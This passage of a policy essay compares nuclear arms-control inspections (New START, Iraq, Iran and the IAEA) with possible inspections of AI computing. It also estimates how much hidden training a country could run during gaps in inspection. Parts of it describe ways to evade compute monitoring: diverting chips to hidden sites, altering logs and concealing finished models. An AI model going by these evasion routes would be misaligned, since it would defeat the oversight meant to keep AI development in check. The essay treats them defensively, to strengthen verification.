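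One reply to this objection is that a frequency makes the evidence less ambiguous, and Jervis himself holds that prior beliefs have less influence when evidence is less ambiguous. A minister told only that power use "rose sharply" can interpret the rise in many ways, but has less freedom if also told that similar rises happened in 140 of the last 700 compliant months. Another reply is that two governments with different starting beliefs should revise them in the same direction when they see the same new evidence, even if they never fully agree.

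Jervis also recommends that decision-makers write down, before events happen, what would count for and against their beliefs. "By knowing what to expect he would know what to be surprised by," he writes. A baseline is a long list of such expectations. Governments could add to it by stating, before a crisis, what they would conclude from a given reading, which would make it harder for them to change the standard later without noticing.

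In the card experiment, people who had correctly recognised one of the odd cards were much quicker to recognise others. Officials who had worked through realistic examples of hidden AI training might similarly be quicker to recognise a real case, so their preparation should include simulated breaches. Jervis would also assign someone to argue for the unpopular explanation. In an AI inspectorate, an analyst could assume each month that a trusted country was cheating and look for the best evidence of it.

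One of Jervis's hypotheses counts against routine monitoring. People can more easily fit contradictory information into what they already believe when it arrives in small pieces than when it comes all at once, because each piece seems too minor to matter. Inspection results would arrive in small pieces, which would help an operator that cheated slowly. A yearly review by people who had not written the monthly reports would put all the small changes together, which on Jervis's view makes them harder to explain away.

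These replies would probably help most with officials who are unsure. A leader who is certain that the rival is cheating can always say the instruments were compromised, but the record might still help others in the government, or allies whose support the leader needs, resist a rash decision.

### What a few well-known cases can support

Able Archer, the Norwegian rocket and the 1973 war show that familiarity can make a frightening exercise look ordinary to the other side's staff, that a clear notice can fail to reach the people who need it, and that a government can use a familiar pattern to hide an attack. The cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Miles remarks that so few such nuclear cases are known that a new reading of one changes the overall picture.

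The famous cases are also not a random sample. Historians study Able Archer because a defector described a panic and a general complained when he retired. If a staff officer recognises a rival's exercise as similar to last year's and takes no action, usually nobody writes about it. The calm Warsaw Pact reports on the exercises of 1980 and 1981 became available only because East European archives opened after the Cold War. Famous cases may therefore understate how useful baselines are. Any undiscovered deceptions would also be missing from the sample, which would make baselines look safer than they are.

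Even in the known cases, it is hard to establish what a baseline contributed. Soviet leaders may have stayed calm in November 1983 because they knew the exercise, because they had a spy at NATO headquarters, or because they thought no American president would start a nuclear war. No one can test how they would have reacted without the earlier exercises. None of the three cases involved a jointly verified record or concerned computing.

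Governments could get more direct evidence from crisis simulations. Separate teams of experienced officials would play through the same standoff, and a random half of the teams would receive the inspection record. The rise in power use would be innocent in some rounds and come from a breach in others. In a few rounds, the inspected party would have spent two years preparing the record to mislead. Organisers could then count how often each team accused an innocent party or missed a breach, and check whether the teams with the record looked at it.

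## When inspections stop

Governments most need a baseline in a crisis, but they are also more likely to stop inspections then. The last count goes out of date as weapons, uranium or chips keep moving. Inspectors lose continuity of knowledge, so if they return later they cannot simply carry on from the old figures. The other side also has to interpret the interruption.

Some parts of a baseline go out of date much faster than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines' missiles would take many months, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. A Russian count of loaded silos would therefore stay useful for much longer than a count of the weapons at a bomber base.

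### New START, 2020 to 2026

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections in nine years when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The pause caused little alarm because both countries had the same reason for it and the treaty's data exchanges and notifications continued.

Inspections under New START never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission that was to discuss the problem. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 and made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine. Russia then stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required, and the United States withheld its own in response.

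From then on, the United States had to rely on national technical means, which could rule out a large breach of the treaty's limits but not a small one. It continued to report no large-scale Russian activity above those limits. But in its 2024 compliance report, it said that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number. Inspectors used to settle such questions by choosing a missile and counting its re-entry vehicles, which a satellite cannot do.

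The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification, but instead of accepting, President Trump called for a better treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still observing the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, but American inspectors have no right to check this.

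From the old counts, each side still knows roughly how many missiles, submarines and bombers the other has, so it can calculate how many warheads they could carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers fully, though it considers this highly unlikely. It also expects military planners to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that they get no regular data.

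### Iraq, 1998 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from a UN commission and the IAEA destroyed much of what they found and installed cameras and other instruments to watch for new production. On 16 December 1998 they left, hours before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspections. The inspectors could not resume this work for almost four years. From 2000, IAEA staff returned once a year to check a store of declared uranium, but they could not check what was happening elsewhere.

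The inspectors had left behind a list of unanswered questions. Iraq said it had destroyed large quantities of weapons and chemical agents on its own in 1991, but it lacked the records to prove this. "Unaccounted for" meant that the figures did not match, but with no new results coming in, Western governments increasingly took it to mean that Iraq still had the weapons.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies admitted in an official estimate that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, but they put it at probably 100 tonnes or more, and possibly as much as 500. They also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They assumed that a government that had cheated before would have used the inspectors' absence to start again. The suspicion was reasonable, but they had few ways to test it. A US Senate committee later found that the agencies had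 depended heavily on the UN inspectors and had no sources of their own inside Iraq's weapons programmes after 1998.

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. In less than four months, a new UN commission under Hans Blix carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. In February, Blix told the Security Council that nobody should conclude the missing weapons existed, but that he could not rule out the possibility. On 7 March, the head of the IAEA reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

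The American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Few outside analysts had considered it likely that his secrecy was hiding a weakness.

### Iran since 2021

In Iran, the IAEA lost its baseline in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it monitored both Iran's uranium and the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to drop its commitments a year later and abandoned the rest on 23 February 2021.

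Some cameras continued recording after that, but Iran kept the recordings. The cameras needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). After the service date of 24 August 2021 passed, the IAEA reported that its confidence had fallen significantly.

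In June 2022 the IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran over undeclared uranium, and Iran responded by disconnecting 27 cameras, according to the Arms Control Association. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the monitoring had to be working again within three or four weeks, World Nuclear News reported in *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. It was not working again by then, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says the agency will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran has made.

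Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants almost daily, so when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, some of the agency's information was much older than the rest.

| What the IAEA checked | Last verification before the attack |
|---|---|
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant at Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stock | 17 May 2025 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
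| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never; Iran announced it on 12 June 2025 |

The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day of the attack, based on its last checks, Iran's own reports and the plants' usual output. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this more highly enriched material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), so less than 2 per cent of it was calculated. The agency knew the plants well enough to estimate a few days of unchecked output with some confidence.

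That estimate was out of date almost immediately. On the day of the attack, Iran wrote to the agency that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. These could have included moving it. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the agency, estimates in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that 16 or more cylinders could hold all the 60 per cent uranium. Each is about a metre long, so a few trucks could probably have carried them.

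The inspectors left for their own safety. Over the following months Iran let them visit almost all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones. By 27 February 2026 the agency had seen regular traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It had also seen activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not determine its purpose without access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again the next day.

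In June 2026, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the agency expected its inspectors to return (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By the agency's report of 13 November, they had been back only to the Bushehr power plant. The agency did not know where the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). It could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Grossi had said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the highly enriched uranium had not moved (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*), but no inspector has confirmed this.

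Iran blames the attacks for the loss of continuity. Its ambassador told the Board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites (Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*). Russia, China and Iran jointly said that inspections could fully resume only after convincing guarantees against further attacks (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*).

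Iran also fears that inspections could help an attacker choose targets. There is a precedent, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. But a government that had hidden its uranium would also refuse access, and could give the same reasons. In terms of the earlier probability example, even compliant governments would often refuse if they had just been bombed, so a refusal only slightly raises the probability that a government has breached the agreement.

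Suspicion may still grow, because new evidence cannot correct it. When an earlier camera failure left a gap in monitoring at one centrifuge workshop, the Arms Control Association expected more speculation that Iran had diverted parts or had something to hide (*IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*).

### Why good findings did not prevent war

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* in June 2025, while the first attacks on Iran were under way. He argues that an inspectorate for AI would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. In Iran, the IAEA largely had the access and reputation it needed, and hardly anyone disputed its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage favours an IAEA for AI and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor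 than nuclear ones, but he argues that such a body would not be enough to prevent a crisis between states whose interests conflict.

The IAEA had found no credible sign of an organised weapons programme under way in Iran, as Rauf notes, but it could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked the next day. The Business Times points out that military action has followed IAEA findings twice. This suggests that governments can use an inspection report to justify force as well as to argue against it, though it does not show that the findings caused the attacks.

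Brundage identifies another limit, which he calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but it was much harder to establish whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. He expects similar problems with AI. Inspectors might be able to monitor the ten largest data centres, but might not easily find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that slowed its automated research.

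All three cases support the claim that a baseline from routine inspections improves governments' judgement. The IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of enriched uranium closely while it had access, but could not locate the stock after losing access. American estimates of Russian warheads became less certain without inspections. In Iraq, the inspectors of 2003 came much closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies had after four years without inspections.

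The cases offer little support for the other claim, that a baseline restrains governments. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. It invaded Iraq in 2003 while inspectors were asking for more time. Russia suspended New START because of the war in Ukraine, and no inspection result could have changed that decision.

These cases all involve a breakdown, so they may understate how often inspections calm a dispute before it becomes dangerous. Brundage himself thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented the Iranian crisis if it had survived. But the deal also limited enrichment and lifted sanctions, so each side had something to lose by ending it. Inspections could not have replaced those terms, though they could assure each side that the bargain was working.

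### Thirty days, 90 days and a year without access

The length of a gap in inspections matters more for AI compute than it did for missiles, because chips arrive quickly and are useful from the day they are installed. In a hypothetical case, a country with a million registered H100s ends all visits and switches off the inspectors' instruments.

The American approvals described earlier covered an average of roughly 5,000 chips a day for Chinese companies. Suppose chips continue to reach this country at that pace, each as fast as an H100, and one in a hundred goes to a hidden site. The site starts using each chip as soon as it arrives, at 40 per cent of its rated speed. The last column shows what a known site with 20,000 H100s could do in the same time if its operator secretly switched it to training.

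| Days without access | Chips delivered | Chips at the hidden site | Processing at the hidden site (FLOP) | Processing at the known site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 90 | 450,000 | 4,500 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 365 | 1.8 million | 18,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

The hidden site's stock grows steadily, but its total processing grows with the square of the time, because the earlier chips keep working as new ones arrive. If d chips a day go to the site, then after T days they have done:

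work = d × T² / 2 chip-days

If 50 more chips enter hidden use each day after inspections stop, they can do 22,500 chip-days of processing in a month and about 3.3 million in a year. The total grows with the square of the gap's length, so a gap three times as long allows nine times as much hidden processing.

After 30 days, the hidden site is about four days short of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling for one training run. After a year, it could have completed a run more than ten times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The real pace may be much slower because not all approved chips arrive. At a tenth of the pace, the site would still perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

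The known site is the more urgent problem. It could complete a run at the MIRI ceiling in only about 35 hours, so inspectors would lose their assurance about its use within two days. Their knowledge of where most chips are would last longer. A very large run, with thousands of chips working for several months, might still be in progress if inspectors returned after 30 days, but the site could start and finish a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP within a 90-day gap.

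The 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a nuclear weapon, which left time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Nobody yet knows the equivalent warning time for AI. Brundage thinks it could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, although the most dangerous activities might take months.

As the country added chips, the inspectors' old register would also cover less of its stock, only about 35 per cent after a year in the example. Foreign suppliers' sales records could still show how many chips the country had imported, which is an advantage over monitoring uranium that a country enriches at home. But these records would not cover chips made domestically.

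### Rebuilding the baseline

Inspectors would begin by recounting the chips against the last verified register. If the register listed serial numbers, they could tell which of the registered chips were missing. The IAEA could start in a similar way in Iran, because it has an accurate count of the tagged cylinders from just before the attacks, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. Rauf still expects the work there to be slow, because inspectors would have to search through rubble that may contain unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds.

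For the million registered chips, inspectors could start with the random sample of about 3,000 suggested earlier. The 1.8 million new chips would be harder to check because nobody would have verified their arrival. Inspectors would need a new declaration and would have to compare it with the suppliers' sales.

Next, inspectors would try to reconstruct what happened during the gap. Repair orders, customers' bills and job logs would help, but the operator would have had months to alter them. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to records that others keep, such as the power company's readings and the network provider's data. Even good records have limits. The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022) describes the task of reviewing about a year and a half of video, if Iran ever handed it over, and quotes the IAEA's warning that "considerable challenges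 would remain" even with complete records.

Missing records can also hurt an honest government. In early 2003 Iraq dug up fragments of bombs it had destroyed in 1991, to show inspectors that the weapons no longer existed. The fragments supported its account but could not prove how much chemical or biological agent the bombs had held. An operator that scrapped 500 broken chips during a gap in inspections should therefore keep the pieces as evidence.

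Inspectors would also interview staff. In Iraq, many scientists refused to speak without an official or a tape recorder present, which made their answers less convincing. Technicians at a data centre might be under similar pressure. Some would have left after a year without inspections, and they might speak more freely if inspectors could find them and the agreement protected them.

After a gap, inspectors would have to learn what normal activity now looks like. Grossi warned that establishing a new baseline for the 2015 deal would take considerable time, and that the baseline would remain partly uncertain, more so the longer the gap lasted (Crisis Group). Iran's programme had also expanded during the gap, and he later said that "going back to baseline is going to be huge" (Crisis Group). At a data centre, new chips and new customers would make the old power readings a poor guide. Inspectors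 might need another year of monthly readings before they could judge whether a reading was unusual, and until then they would probably raise more false alarms.

If nobody recorded what the chips computed while inspections were stopped, inspectors could later calculate only the maximum amount of computation the chips could have done. For the known site after a year, that is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a suspicious government might assume that all of it went into forbidden training. Recounting the chips would not settle the matter. Even if every chip were back in its declared place, the owner could still be hiding a finished model, which is easy to copy and fits on a few drives.

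An agreement could reduce this loss by requiring the instruments to keep recording when visits stop. They would need enough sealed storage and power for a year or more, which the cameras in Iran lacked. The operator could also keep making a digital fingerprint of each job. The data would stay in the building until inspectors returned. The IAEA is now trying something similar after the fact by asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

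A government could still switch the instruments off, but it would have fewer innocent reasons to do so. A country that fears air strikes can plausibly say that visiting inspectors might reveal targets. It could not easily say the same of a sealed recorder that sends nothing out of the building, so switching it off would be stronger evidence of a breach than refusing a visit.
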